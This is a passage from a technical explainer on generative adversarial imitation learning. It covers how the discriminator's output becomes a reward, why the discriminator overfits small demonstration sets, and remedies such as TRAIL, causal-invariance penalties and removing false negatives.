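# Discriminator overfitting in generative adversarial imitation learning and the non-negative risk correction

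## How adversarial imitation learning turns a classifier into a reward

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, without a score for its own performance. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is one of the field's standard methods, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) teaches it as one of three foundational ones. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the method, which trains two neural networks side by side. The first network chooses actions. The second, the discriminator, is a classifier that learns to tell the first network's behaviour from the expert's, and its output serves as the missing score. When there are few recordings, the discriminator can memorise them, and the first network then learns nothing from its output. One proposed repair, the non-negative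 risk correction, comes from positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier when only one of the two classes has trustworthy labels.

For a simulated walking robot, the environment is the simulator. At each time step, the robot is in a state (such as its joint angles and velocities) and takes an action (such as a set of motor torques), and the environment moves it to the next state. The policy, written π, is the rule that picks actions from states, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is the record of one run. It is called an expert demonstration if it was produced by the expert, which may be a person or another program, and a rollout if it was produced by the learning policy.

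Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, using a reward, which is a number for each step that is high when things go well. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down that reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) motivates imitation learning on the grounds that demonstrations are often much easier to get than a good reward function.

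### Why not just copy the actions

The obvious way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behavioural cloning does this with supervised learning, training the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. It has the advantage of needing no environment during training.

A cloned policy trains on the expert's states but has to act in the states its own actions lead to. If the robot leans a little further than the expert ever did, no demonstration covers that posture. Its next action is partly a guess, and a bad guess takes it further from the data. This problem is called compounding error, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) is its classic statement. A policy with an independent 1% chance of error at each step completes a 100-step run without error only about 37% of the time, and an early error can lead to errors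 at every later step. The total error can therefore grow with the square of the run's length. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), quadratic growth is the worst case when actions are discrete. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as torques, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system that is itself stable.

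GAIL addresses this by training the policy in the environment. The policy receives a reward in the states it actually reaches, including those that follow a mistake, so returning to expert-like behaviour increases its reward. Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the hardest task, a three-dimensional humanoid, cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried. However, GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

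The case against cloning is not conclusive. On Reacher, a simple arm task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* offers preliminary evidence that more expressive policies may escape the exponential growth. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, point to theoretical guarantees for cloning that rule out any general claim that practice in the environment is necessary. The argument for adversarial imitation is mostly practical and applies when practice is easy to obtain but demonstrations are scarce, which is also when the discriminator has the least to learn from.

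### The training loop

The practitioner collects the demonstrations once and starts the policy and the discriminator D from random weights. Each round then goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its rollouts.
2. Draw a batch of states from the demonstrations and an equal batch from the rollouts. Label the demonstration states 1 and the rollout states 0, however good the rollouts may be. Adjust D to lower the cross-entropy loss, −E_e[log D(s)] − E_π[log(1 − D(s))], where E_e is an average over expert states and E_π an average over the policy's states.
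3. Score the rollout states with the updated D and give the policy the reward r(s) = −log(1 − D(s)).
4. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, as if the environment had supplied that reward.
5. Return to step 1.

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. An expert state adds 0.01 to the loss if D assigns a probability of 0.99 that it came from the expert, and 4.6 if D assigns a probability of 0.01.

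Written as a single objective, the loop looks for

min over π, max over D: E_e[log D(s)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s))] − λH(π)

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and λ is the weight the designer gives it. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except Reacher. The discriminator is trained to maximize the expression and the policy to minimize it, which is why the method is called adversarial. The survey *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) notes that practitioners alternate partial updates of the two networks and never train the discriminator to its optimum.

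Ho and Ermon's discriminator takes a state and an action. When the demonstrations contain no actions, as with motion capture, the discriminator takes single states or pairs of consecutive states. The mathematics is the same in each case, so D(s) can stand for all of them.

Step 2 requires choosing how far back the discriminator's policy samples go. Implementations commonly store rollouts in a replay buffer and draw these samples from it. In the open-source library `imitation`, the buffer by default holds only the most recent batch. A larger buffer also holds rollouts from older policies, so the states labelled as the policy's come from a stretch of training rather than from the current policy alone. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) trains language models with this kind of loop, and in one experiment adds past outputs to the discriminator's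 batches so that the discriminator does not forget what earlier versions of the model produced.

### Which class is 1

Papers use different labels for expert and policy behaviour, which flips signs in their formulas. Ho and Ermon label the policy's behaviour 1 and the expert's 0, and have the policy minimise a cost of log D. The imitation library uses the opposite labels. A comment in its source code derives the corresponding reward, −log(1 − D), by replacing D with 1 − D and changing the sign of the cost. The library's choice matches *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), the image-generation work from which GAIL borrowed its two-network game, where real data are labelled 1. It also matches recent robotics papers such as *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026).

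From here on, D(s) is the estimated probability that state s comes from the expert, so 1 means expert and 0 means policy. Combining the 2016 cost with this convention will train the policy to avoid states that look like the expert's.

### The ideal discriminator

What does D converge to if nothing goes wrong? Let p_e(s) be how often the expert visits state s and p_π(s) how often the policy does. (Strictly these are discounted frequencies, in which later time steps count for less, scaled to sum to one.) Suppose both are known exactly and D is free to take any value at each state. The best value at s then depends on nothing but s: it is whatever maximises

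p_e(s) log D + p_π(s) log(1 − D).

The derivative with respect to D is p_e/D − p_π/(1 − D). Setting it to zero gives p_e(1 − D) = p_π D, and so

D*(s) = p_e(s) / (p_e(s) + p_π(s)).

The density ratio w(s) = p_e(s)/p_π(s) is how many times as often the expert visits state s as the policy does. Dividing the numerator and denominator of D* by p_π gives D* = w/(1 + w). So in the ideal case, the output of a classifier trained only to tell expert states from policy states shows how the two distributions differ at every state.

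If the policy visits every state exactly as often as the expert, w is 1 and D* is 1/2 everywhere, so even the best possible classifier does no better than chance. Following earlier work, Chirra and colleagues add the converse that if D reaches its optimum in every round, training converges to a policy that visits states as often as the expert does. In practice, an output near 1/2 is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, since a discriminator that has learned nothing also outputs 1/2.

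Since 1 − D* = 1/(1 + w), the reward −log(1 − D*) equals log(1 + w), where log is the natural logarithm.

| Density ratio w | Who visits the state more | D* | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | policy, ten times as often | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | both equally | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10 | expert, ten times as often | 0.91 | 2.40 |

The policy therefore gets the highest reward in states that the expert visits often and the policy rarely visits. As the policy visits those states more often, p_π rises, so w and the reward fall. At a perfect match, the reward is 0.69 in every state and the policy has nothing to gain by changing.

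The reward has no upper limit as D approaches 1. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes how small changes in D near 1 can cause violent policy updates, and lists capping the reward as one remedy. As D approaches 0, the reward flattens out. A state with w = 0.001 gets a reward of about 0.001 and a state with w = 0.01 gets about 0.010, so a tenfold improvement in w raises the reward by only about 0.009. Reinforcement learning relies on differences in reward, and there are hardly any if every state in the rollouts scores close to zero.

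Related methods turn the same ratio into a reward differently. In Chirra and colleagues' comparison, AIRL uses log w, which is negative wherever the policy visits more often than the expert does, and a common variant of GAIL uses log D. Burnwal and colleagues present log w as GAIL's own reward, so it is worth checking which formula a paper uses.

### Where adversarial imitation is in use

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list work on driving, text generation and synthetic records of how people move around a city. One of the mobility systems keeps each person's discriminator with that person's data and sends only rewards to the central server.

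Humanoid robotics is probably the busiest area for adversarial imitation learning at the moment. Work there usually uses an adversarial motion prior, a discriminator that learns from human motion capture and rewards the robot for moving like a person. *M3imic* (2026) describes this as one of two main directions in imitation-driven humanoid control, the other being motion tracking, where the robot follows a reference movement pose by pose. The adversarial reward generally supplements a task reward. *DAMP* (2026) adds a style reward to a task reward, and *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) weights the task at 0.9 and the motion prior at 0.1. If the discriminator stopped giving useful scores, the task reward would still encourage the robot to walk where its operator sends it.

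Bou and colleagues' only reward comes from a discriminator, a language model that reads an answer and estimates the probability D that it came from a set of reference answers. They use D directly because it is bounded and made training more stable. On four-digit multiplication, this method matched training with an exact answer-checker, though the model never learned from the checker. They also skip discriminator updates whenever its recent accuracy rises above a threshold, so that it doesn't become too strong too quickly and leave the generator without a useful signal.

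### A few demonstrations and endless rollouts

The derivation of D* assumed that p_e and p_π are known, but in practice we only have samples from each. We can collect more states from p_π by running the policy again, as long as we have the compute, but for p_e we have only a fixed set of recorded demonstrations.

The set of expert demonstrations is often small. Chirra and colleagues use ten demonstrations per task and keep every twentieth step, which leaves 500 state-action pairs for their 1,000-step locomotion episodes. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) divides 90 clips of human evasive movement among four discriminators, one for each direction of escape. The worked example in the imitation library's documentation uses 60 demonstration episodes of a pole-balancing task and recommends 800,000 training steps to match the expert. In every round, the discriminator takes eight updates, each with 1,024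 expert samples, all drawn from the same 60 episodes. Zhou and colleagues build this imbalance into their theory by keeping the expert dataset fixed while each episode adds a new learner trajectory.

*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) calls the discriminator one gets in practice an "empirical discriminator", as opposed to the ideal one. Ho and Ermon were aware of the difference from the start. They point out that in a large environment, a finite sample puts the expert's frequency at exactly zero for most states and actions, so a policy that matched those frequencies exactly would have to avoid all of them merely because they weren't recorded. They therefore penalised mismatches smoothly and used a neural network to generalise between the recorded points. However, the cross-entropy loss doesn't ensure that the network generalises, because memorising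 the recordings lowers the loss too.

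## How a discriminator comes to recognise the recordings instead of the behaviour

A discriminator D overfits when it scores the demonstrations it trained on as expert but not new demonstrations by the same expert. To check for this, the practitioner holds out some demonstrations before training and never uses them to adjust D. Suppose D averages 0.95 on the training demonstrations. An average of 0.93 on the held-out ones would show that D has picked up something the expert's runs have in common, whereas an average of 0.15 would show that it has only learned to recognise the particular recordings it trained on.

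Whether a gap counts as large depends on how the rollouts score. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, studied the same problem in image generators and divided one gap by another:

r_v = (mean D on training data − mean D on held-out data) / (mean D on training data − mean D on generated data)

Karras and colleagues averaged the network's raw outputs rather than probabilities, but the same idea applies here. With rollouts in place of generated images, r_v is 0 if D scores fresh demonstrations like the ones it trained on, and 1 if it scores them like rollouts. If the rollouts average 0.10, r_v is 0.02 and 0.94 in the two cases above. Karras and colleagues trained the same generator on subsets of different sizes from the same image collections. Every run began similarly, but the generated images eventually stopped improving and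 got worse, and this happened sooner with smaller subsets. As it happened, the discriminator began to score held-out images like generated ones. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still gives r_v as a measure of overfitting.

Karras and colleagues preferred another measure, the share of training examples that the discriminator scores as real, which needs no held-out data. This measure would mislead in imitation learning because a robot that cannot yet stand is easy to tell from an expert, so the discriminator can get every example right without memorising anything. Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*, describe this early saturation as a key difficulty of adversarial imitation, especially on rough terrain and in manipulation. Early saturation also leaves the policy without a useful reward, but the discriminator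 would still score held-out demonstrations as expert.

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) ran an early held-out test in imitation learning in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*. They trained on eight expert trajectories from each of two games, then measured how often the discriminator classified unseen trajectories from the same expert as the policy's. They took any rate above 50% as overfitting. That threshold is lenient, because a sound discriminator should recognise most unseen expert frames until the policy matches the expert, and only then should its error rate be 50%. Training the discriminator on rollouts from several recent rounds cut the rate drastically but did not eliminate the overfitting.

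One of their results, on the racing game Enduro, shows the risk of relying on the held-out test alone. Feeding the discriminator a compressed encoding of the screen reduced overfitting more than giving it about sixteen times as many raw frames, but the larger dataset improved the policy's play more.

### Why a flexible network can always separate the samples

Suppose D can take any value at any state, and we train it on a finite set of recorded states and an equal number of rollout states. Sinn and Rawat (2017), in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training*, derived the best such discriminator. At any state s in the data,

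D(s) = (demonstration samples equal to s) / (demonstration samples equal to s + rollout samples equal to s).

The best D on a finite sample is given by the formula for D*, with counts in place of the true frequencies. Joint angles and velocities vary continuously, so a rollout almost never reproduces a recorded state exactly. The best D is therefore exactly 1 on every recorded state and 0 on every rollout state, however good the policy has become. At all other states its value is arbitrary, because the loss does not depend on it.

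A real network cannot take any value at every input, but it can be large enough to fit any labels on a finite training set. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) constructs a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. For 500 recorded and 500 rollout points of 20 numbers each, that is 2,020 weights. An ordinary discriminator with two hidden layers of 256 units has over 65,000. The construction shows only that suitable weights exist, but the paper also reports that standard networks trained on randomly labelled images reached zero training error.

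Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks, identical except for their random starting weights, on the same images with the same random labels, which the networks could only memorise. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they became more confident and disagreed more with each other.

The networks also memorised the random labels quickly. According to the fitted curve, they needed about 36 presentations of each image to get 95% of the labels right, and more when the dataset was smaller. In the `imitation` library's worked example, the discriminator draws 8,192 expert samples per round, so it would go through a set of 500 recorded pairs about 16 times each round. The comparison is rough because image classifiers and discriminators differ in many ways, but a GAIL run repeats this over many rounds.

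A GAIL discriminator also differs from these networks because its rollouts change every round while the demonstrations stay the same, so memorising old rollouts helps it little. D is therefore likely to be high at the recorded states and low almost everywhere the policy goes, and the remaining variation among the low scores probably depends little on the quality of the behaviour.

### What this does to the reward

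If D falls to 0.05 on all rollouts, the reward −log(1 − D) is about 0.05 at every step whether the robot walks or crawls in circles, so the policy has no differences in per-step reward to learn from. If episodes end when the robot falls, the policy can still increase its total reward by keeping the robot up longer, but any constant positive reward would have the same effect, regardless of what the expert did.

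In practice the scores will not be exactly equal, and many reinforcement learning algorithms rescale rewards so that small differences count as much as large ones. Rescaling helps only if those small differences still reflect the quality of the behaviour; otherwise it amplifies noise.

Image generation has a related problem. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that when real and generated data do not overlap, there is a perfect discriminator whose gradient is zero at every data point. The generator learns from this gradient. If D is within ε of the perfect discriminator, the generator's gradient is at most a constant times ε/(1 − ε), so it shrinks towards zero as D approaches the perfect discriminator. They also froze a generator that already made remarkably good images and trained a new discriminator against it.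 The discriminator reached perfect accuracy, sometimes in under 50 updates. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) still lists this as a problem for adversarial training.

In standard GAIL, the policy learns only by comparing the rewards of states it has visited, not by following the discriminator's derivatives, so a flat discriminator hurts it by making those rewards equal. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) does use the derivatives, and its experiments had the same problem. With few expert examples, the discriminator could always tell expert from policy unless the experimenters added noise to the expert data.

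### Accidents and systematic differences

A discriminator can memorise incidental details of individual demonstrations, such as where a cup stood in the seventh recording. It can also rely on a systematic difference between the expert's data and the policy's, such as brighter lighting or a darker gripper in all the expert's videos. Both are spurious features, meaning they separate expert from policy but have no bearing on the task, and either can ruin the reward. They need different remedies, and the held-out test detects only the memorised details.

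| Why D separates the data | Held-out demonstrations score as | A new expert run in the policy's own environment scores as | More demonstrations from the same setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The policy still behaves badly | expert | expert | not needed |
| D memorised accidents | policy | policy | help |
| D uses a systematic difference | expert | policy | do not help |

More demonstrations make memorising harder because the network has to store each one, while the behaviour they share stays the same. Attri and Guth found that networks need to be wider to memorise larger sets of random labels, whereas true labels were easy to fit across a broad range of widths. More demonstrations don't make it harder to use a feature that every recording shares, such as a dark gripper, because the network has only one fact to learn whether there are ten demonstrations or 10,000.

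The distinction between systematic and accidental differences is less clear than it looks in the table. Suppose someone records 100 demonstrations on one sunny afternoon, and the policy practises under lamps. Sunlight is then a systematic difference. Another 1,000 demonstrations from the same afternoon would not remove it, and held-out demonstrations from that afternoon would not expose it, because they share the same light. If the recordings were spread over a month, the light would vary between them and be more like an accidental difference. More data therefore solves the problem only if the new data vary in the relevant respect.

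It also matters whether the policy can remove the difference. If the expert always moves slowly, the policy will learn to slow down because it is rewarded for looking like the expert, whether or not speed matters for the task, and D can then no longer use speed to tell them apart. But a robot cannot change the lighting, so a difference in lighting remains available to D. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* that spurious features may for this reason be a worse problem in control than in image generation, where the generator determines every pixel the discriminator receives.

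A single incidental detail can also identify a whole recording. If a cup stays in the same place throughout a demonstration, its position identifies every frame, so the discriminator has to memorise only one position per demonstration.

### The extra blocks

Żołna and colleagues demonstrated this last effect with simulated robot arms. People recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by steering the arm with a hand-operated controller. The discriminator's input was a single camera frame, without the action. The experimenters used a score only for evaluation, counting one point for each step at which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode.

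In the *lift* task, the arm has to pick up a red block, and all the methods did reasonably well. The experimenters then added a blue block and a green block that had no role in the task. Behavioural cloning did about as well as before, but every GAIL baseline got worse. According to Żołna and colleagues, the discriminators had reached perfect accuracy by memorising the starting positions of the blocks in all 100 demonstrations. They argue that general-purpose regularisation cannot prevent this, because the discriminator has to read block positions from the image anyway to judge whether the arm is lifting the right one.

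A "seeded" version of the experiment tested this explanation by starting training episodes with block positions taken from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use the positions to identify the expert's frames. GAIL did much better, although evaluation still used fresh positions. This is good evidence for the explanation because the experiment removed the suspected cue and left the rest of the task unchanged.

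They also collected 25 held-out demonstrations for the version with extra blocks. The GAIL discriminator's scores approached 1 for its training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 for the held-out ones, so it misclassified new human demonstrations as the policy's.

Żołna and colleagues say that spurious associations resemble overfitting but are distinct from it. That is right for the gripper colour discussed below. Memorising block positions, however, is plainly overfitting, because it doesn't help the discriminator recognise held-out demonstrations, and enough training demonstrations should in principle make it useless. How many it would take is unknown, because every task in the study had 100.

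### Constraining sets and early stopping

Their remedy, TRAIL, requires the designer to supply two "constraining sets" of frames, one from expert episodes and one from the policy's, that differ only in irrelevant ways. By default, these are the first ten frames of each episode, before either the expert or the policy has done much. If the discriminator can tell those frames apart, it must be using something other than skill.

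Let G be the usual GAIL objective, the sum of log D over expert frames and log(1 − D) over policy frames. TRAIL trains the discriminator to maximise

G(ordinary frames) − 1[accuracy on constraining frames ≥ ½] · G(constraining frames),

where the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. While D does no better than guessing on the early frames, the second term is absent and training proceeds as in GAIL. Once its accuracy there reaches one half, the second term pushes D to get those frames wrong, until it has unlearned whatever gave them away.

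Frames from a random policy, run in both the expert's setup and the learner's, worked about as well. Using 1 to 20 early frames worked fine, but results gradually declined beyond that, presumably because later frames contain some of the behaviour that D is supposed to judge. The method can only remove cues that appear in the constraining sets, so D could still rely on a difference that emerges late in an episode.

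TRAIL also uses actor early stopping, which cuts rollouts short. As the policy improves, more of its frames show success, but the discriminator is still trained to label them 0, which pushes it towards irrelevant cues. Żołna and colleagues therefore end a rollout once its score has stayed above the episode's median so far for ten steps in a row. Success then rarely appears in the policy's data, so D can still use it to identify the expert. Stopping after a fixed number of steps also worked when tuned, but the best number differed between tasks.

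Early stopping alone was not enough for the harder tasks. TRAIL reached expert level on all four main tasks, while GAIL with early stopping did worse on each and failed completely at inserting a block.

The experimenters then changed the colour of the expert's gripper to imitate how wear alters a real robot after the recordings are made. GAIL with early stopping got worse at *lift*, even though its training images already had randomly altered brightness and contrast, while TRAIL outperformed the expert. When they combined the new gripper with the extra blocks, GAIL made no progress and TRAIL still succeeded, though more slowly. So the constraining sets helped with a systematic difference as well as with memorised chance details.

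The image alterations mattered a great deal. In the comparisons above, every discriminator trained on images with added noise and random changes in colour, cropping and rotation. The experimenters also ran both methods without these alterations and recorded the best average reward in the first 12 hours of training.

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
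| *lift* | GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 115 |
| *lift* | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
| *lift* with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | about 30 | about 5 |
| *lift* with extra blocks | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

With the extra blocks, augmentation alone reached 30 and constraining sets alone reached 10, compared with 180 for the two combined, so TRAIL's results should not be attributed to the constraining sets alone. Constraining sets may do poorly by themselves because, without augmentation, the discriminator can memorise later frames pixel by pixel, which a constraint on the first ten frames would not prevent.

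### How harmful is perfect separation?

Żołna and colleagues also tested the worst case, an "oracle" discriminator that gave a reward of 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every frame from the policy, regardless of what the policy did. On *lift*, the policy eventually earned about half of TRAIL's reward, although by the argument so far it should have learned nothing.

The replay buffer probably explains this. The agents learned from the experience stored there, and the experimenters had added the demonstrations to the agents' own rollouts. The agents never received a reward for their own frames, but they could still learn from the demonstrations that the expert's states led to reward, and the policy could learn to head for those states. *SQIL* (2019) is built on this scheme. It gives constant rewards of 1 for demonstrations and 0 for new experience, fills each batch with equal parts of the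 two, and trains no discriminator.

Perfect separation is therefore much worse for some learners than for others. An agent that trains only on its own latest rollouts, as in the original GAIL, gets the same reward everywhere and has nothing else to learn from. An agent with demonstrations in its buffer can still make some progress on an easy task, so its success does not show that its discriminator was any good.

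The fallback has limits, since the oracle agents averaged less than 5 points out of 200 with the extra blocks. The value network may have had the same problem as the discriminator, tying high value to the block arrangements in the 100 demonstrations, but the experiment did not test this.

### Penalising cues that change between settings

Constraining sets require someone to know where the irrelevant differences will appear. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) tries to remove that requirement. It divides the discriminator's inputs into causal features, which bear on whether behaviour is expert, and spurious ones. Its standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background, because the cows in its training photographs stood on grass and the camels on sand. A causal feature should have the same relation to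 the label in every setting, while a spurious feature's relation to it will vary. Penalising relations that vary should therefore steer the discriminator towards the causal features.

In each setting e, the penalty multiplies the discriminator's raw output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures whether changing w would lower the loss:

loss in setting e + λ · (slope of that loss with respect to w, at w = 1)²

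Suppose a background cue identifies the expert 90% of the time in one lab and 60% of the time in another. A discriminator trained on equal amounts of data from both will treat the cue as 75% reliable and give a raw output of log 3, or about 1.1. The right output in the first lab is log 9, so the multiplier w should be 2. In the second lab it is about 0.4, so w should be roughly 0.37. The slope is therefore non-zero in both labs, and both add to D's penalty. A cue that was 75% reliable in both labs would add no penalty.

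This relies on the data coming from different settings. Ovinnikov and Buhmann say that pooling demonstrations from several experts meets this requirement, as does a replay buffer with rollouts from many past policies. Neither would reveal gripper colour as a spurious cue if the gripper were dark in every demonstration and light in every rollout, because the colour would be equally reliable in every setting.

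When the policy learned from a replay buffer, the penalty raised GAIL's average return on all four simulated locomotion tasks, with ten demonstrations for each. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the return rose from 2,163 to 4,291, though the spread between runs was well over 1,000. The expert scored 4,304. An ordinary penalty on the discriminator's gradients gave lower returns on all four tasks. When the policy learned only from fresh rollouts, the gradient penalty gave a clearly higher return on HalfCheetah (4,118 against 2,788), and all versions failed on Ant.

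The results on a simple navigation task are more mixed than the consistent positive effect the paper describes. With two discriminator updates per round, GAIL performed better without the penalty than with it at any of the four strengths.

It is also unclear whether invariance explains the gains. When a cue separates the classes perfectly, a larger w always lowers the loss, so a strong penalty can hold D near 1/2 whichever cue D uses. The locomotion experiments set λ to 50. The paper measures the policies' returns but does not compare the discriminator's scores on training and held-out demonstrations, which would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

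### Moderate accuracy is not proof of a useful reward

Perfect discriminator accuracy is a warning sign, but moderate accuracy does not guarantee good imitation. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL on a two-player tabletop game in which each robot moves a peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. They stopped updating D whenever its accuracy on rollouts exceeded 75%. Training was stable, with accuracy between 55% and 60%, but the policy played poorly. It drifted passively towards the centre, and its peg ended up in a goal more often than a cloned policy's did.

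When the experimenters varied only the distance between the peg and the ball, the discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance grew, as it should. But its raw output ranged only from 0.00 to 0.09, which puts D between 0.50 and 0.52. Under the reward −log(1 − D), the agent would earn about 0.74 right next to the ball and 0.69 far away from it.

Sohm and colleagues don't claim that this narrow range caused the poor play, and the policy's higher speed is another possible cause. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the policy could go up to 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator received the actions as well as the states, so a fully trained one could have separated the two on speed alone. Its accuracy near 50% therefore did not show that the policy had come to resemble the expert. The result comes from a single trained policy, so it is a counterexample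 but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, give a second example, from a robot arm trained to put objects on a plate. With a discriminator that was 99.8% accurate, the policy's success rate went from 26.2% to 25.4%. Weakening the discriminator until its accuracy stayed between 70% and 80% left success at about 26%. A further redesign, with accuracy of about 78%, produced 26.2% again. When they kept that discriminator recipe but raised the policy's learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.00005, success rose to 68.8%. The runs differed in length, so the learning rate may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the redesigned discriminator provided a usable reward, even though the policy had not improved in the earlier run.

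## Successful rollouts labelled as failures

GAIL labels expert recordings 1 and policy rollouts 0, even when the policy lifts a block as well as the expert does. Xu and Denil (2019) argue in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* that this labelling is a cause of discriminator overfitting.

1. In most imitation problems the designer wants the task done, so the reward should be high for success and low for failure.
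2. GAIL labels every rollout 0.
3. As the policy improves, more of its rollouts succeed.
4. The discriminator must therefore either score success lower or find some other difference between the demonstrations and the rollouts.

A false negative is a successful rollout with the label 0. There are hardly any at the start of training, because an untrained policy nearly always fails, and they accumulate only if the policy improves.

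### What the wrong labels do to the discriminator

Training would push the discriminator D to use differences other than success, because success alone can't separate demonstrations from successful rollouts. Suppose D can only detect whether a run succeeded, all the demonstrations succeeded, and a share k of the rollouts did. With equal numbers of demonstrations and rollouts, there are k successful rollouts for every successful demonstration, so the best D scores successes 1/(1 + k) and failures 0.

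| Share of rollouts that succeed | D for a success | Reward for a success | Loss that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.62 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 2.40 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.75 | 1.31 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The reward for success shrinks but stays well above the reward for failure, which is always 0. So wrong labels would not ruin a discriminator that could detect only success. A real discriminator can also memorise the demonstrations, which would bring its loss close to zero. Memorising would reduce the loss by only 0.06 at a 1% success rate, but by 1.39 at 100%. False negatives therefore push D towards memorising as the policy improves.

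Labelling successful rollouts as failures is a separate fault from memorising. If every batch contained fresh demonstrations, D would have nothing to memorise, but successful rollouts would still be labelled 0. D could then lower its loss by using any systematic difference between the expert's successes and the policy's, such as a human operator's habit of pausing before closing the gripper. The held-out test cannot detect D's use of such a difference.

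Even a large fixed set of demonstrations does not fully prevent memorising. In one experiment in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, a small network trained on samples from two bell-shaped distributions still gave scores far from the ideal ones when the dataset was made large enough to characterise both. The paper describes good generated samples as "mislabeled". *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN* (2020) describes the same problem in image generators and proposes letting the discriminator count the best generated images as real.

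### The objection that nothing is mislabelled

One could reply that the label 0 means only that a run came from the policy, which is true whether the run succeeded or failed. Ho and Ermon derived GAIL as a way to match the expert's distribution of states and actions. Leaving aside the entropy term, their policy minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its own distribution and the expert's, which is zero only when the two are identical. *Generative Adversarial Networks* proves that, with an ideal discriminator, the game's objective reaches its minimum of −log 4 only at a perfect match. The loss of 1.39 in the table's last row is this minimum with the sign reversed. On this view, a score of 1/2 for a successful rollout is correct and means that training has finished.

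Whether this reply works depends partly on the discriminator. If D were trained on the exact distributions, its loss could not fall below 1.39 at a perfect match, so using irrelevant differences would not lower it. But on a finite sample, D can lower its loss further by memorising, so training does not lead to a score of 1/2, and the false-negative argument is a better guide to what will happen.

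Whether such a label is wrong also depends on what the designer wants. Suppose the expert always walks around an obstacle on the left, and the policy learns to walk around it on the right just as quickly. An ideal discriminator gives the right-hand route a score of 0, the same as for walking into the obstacle. That score is correct if the aim is to move like the expert, as it is for a motion prior that should make a humanoid walk like a person. If the aim is only to get past the obstacle, the score is wrong, and more data will not correct it. Ho and Ermon derived their method from the goal of matching the expert, but they evaluated their policies on each task's true cost function, so they cared about the task as well.

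A score of 1/2 can cause problems even when it is correct. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a language model against a critic that read one answer at a time and classified it as the expert's or the policy's. The policy earned 1 if its answer was classified as the expert's and 0 otherwise. Once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, the critic can only guess, so the reward becomes random. Cai and colleagues found that training with this critic was unstable, and replaced it with one that compares the policy's answer with an expert answer to the same question and can return a tie.

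On the two mathematical tasks, the critic received a reward of 0.55 for declaring a tie, slightly more than the 0.5 it could expect from guessing. Declaring a tie was therefore the better choice whenever the critic was less than 55% sure of its guess. It came to declare ties about 70% of the time. Removing the tie option lowered the policy's final performance from 41.3% to 38.6%. The effect is modest, but it suggests that a discriminator benefits from having a way to rate a rollout as equal to a demonstration.

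### Taking the successes out

In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) measured how much harm false negatives do in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows written instructions. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it. In the GoToLocal task, it has to go to an object, such as a yellow key. In PickupLoc, the instruction also describes where the object is relative to the agent's starting position, and in PutNextLocal, the agent has to put one object next to another. The discriminator takes the instruction and the whole trajectory as input, and the policy gets its reward at the end of the episode.

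The Oracle Filtering diagnostic uses the environment's success signal to remove successful rollouts from the discriminator's negative examples. The policy never receives that signal as a reward, and the rest of training stays the same.

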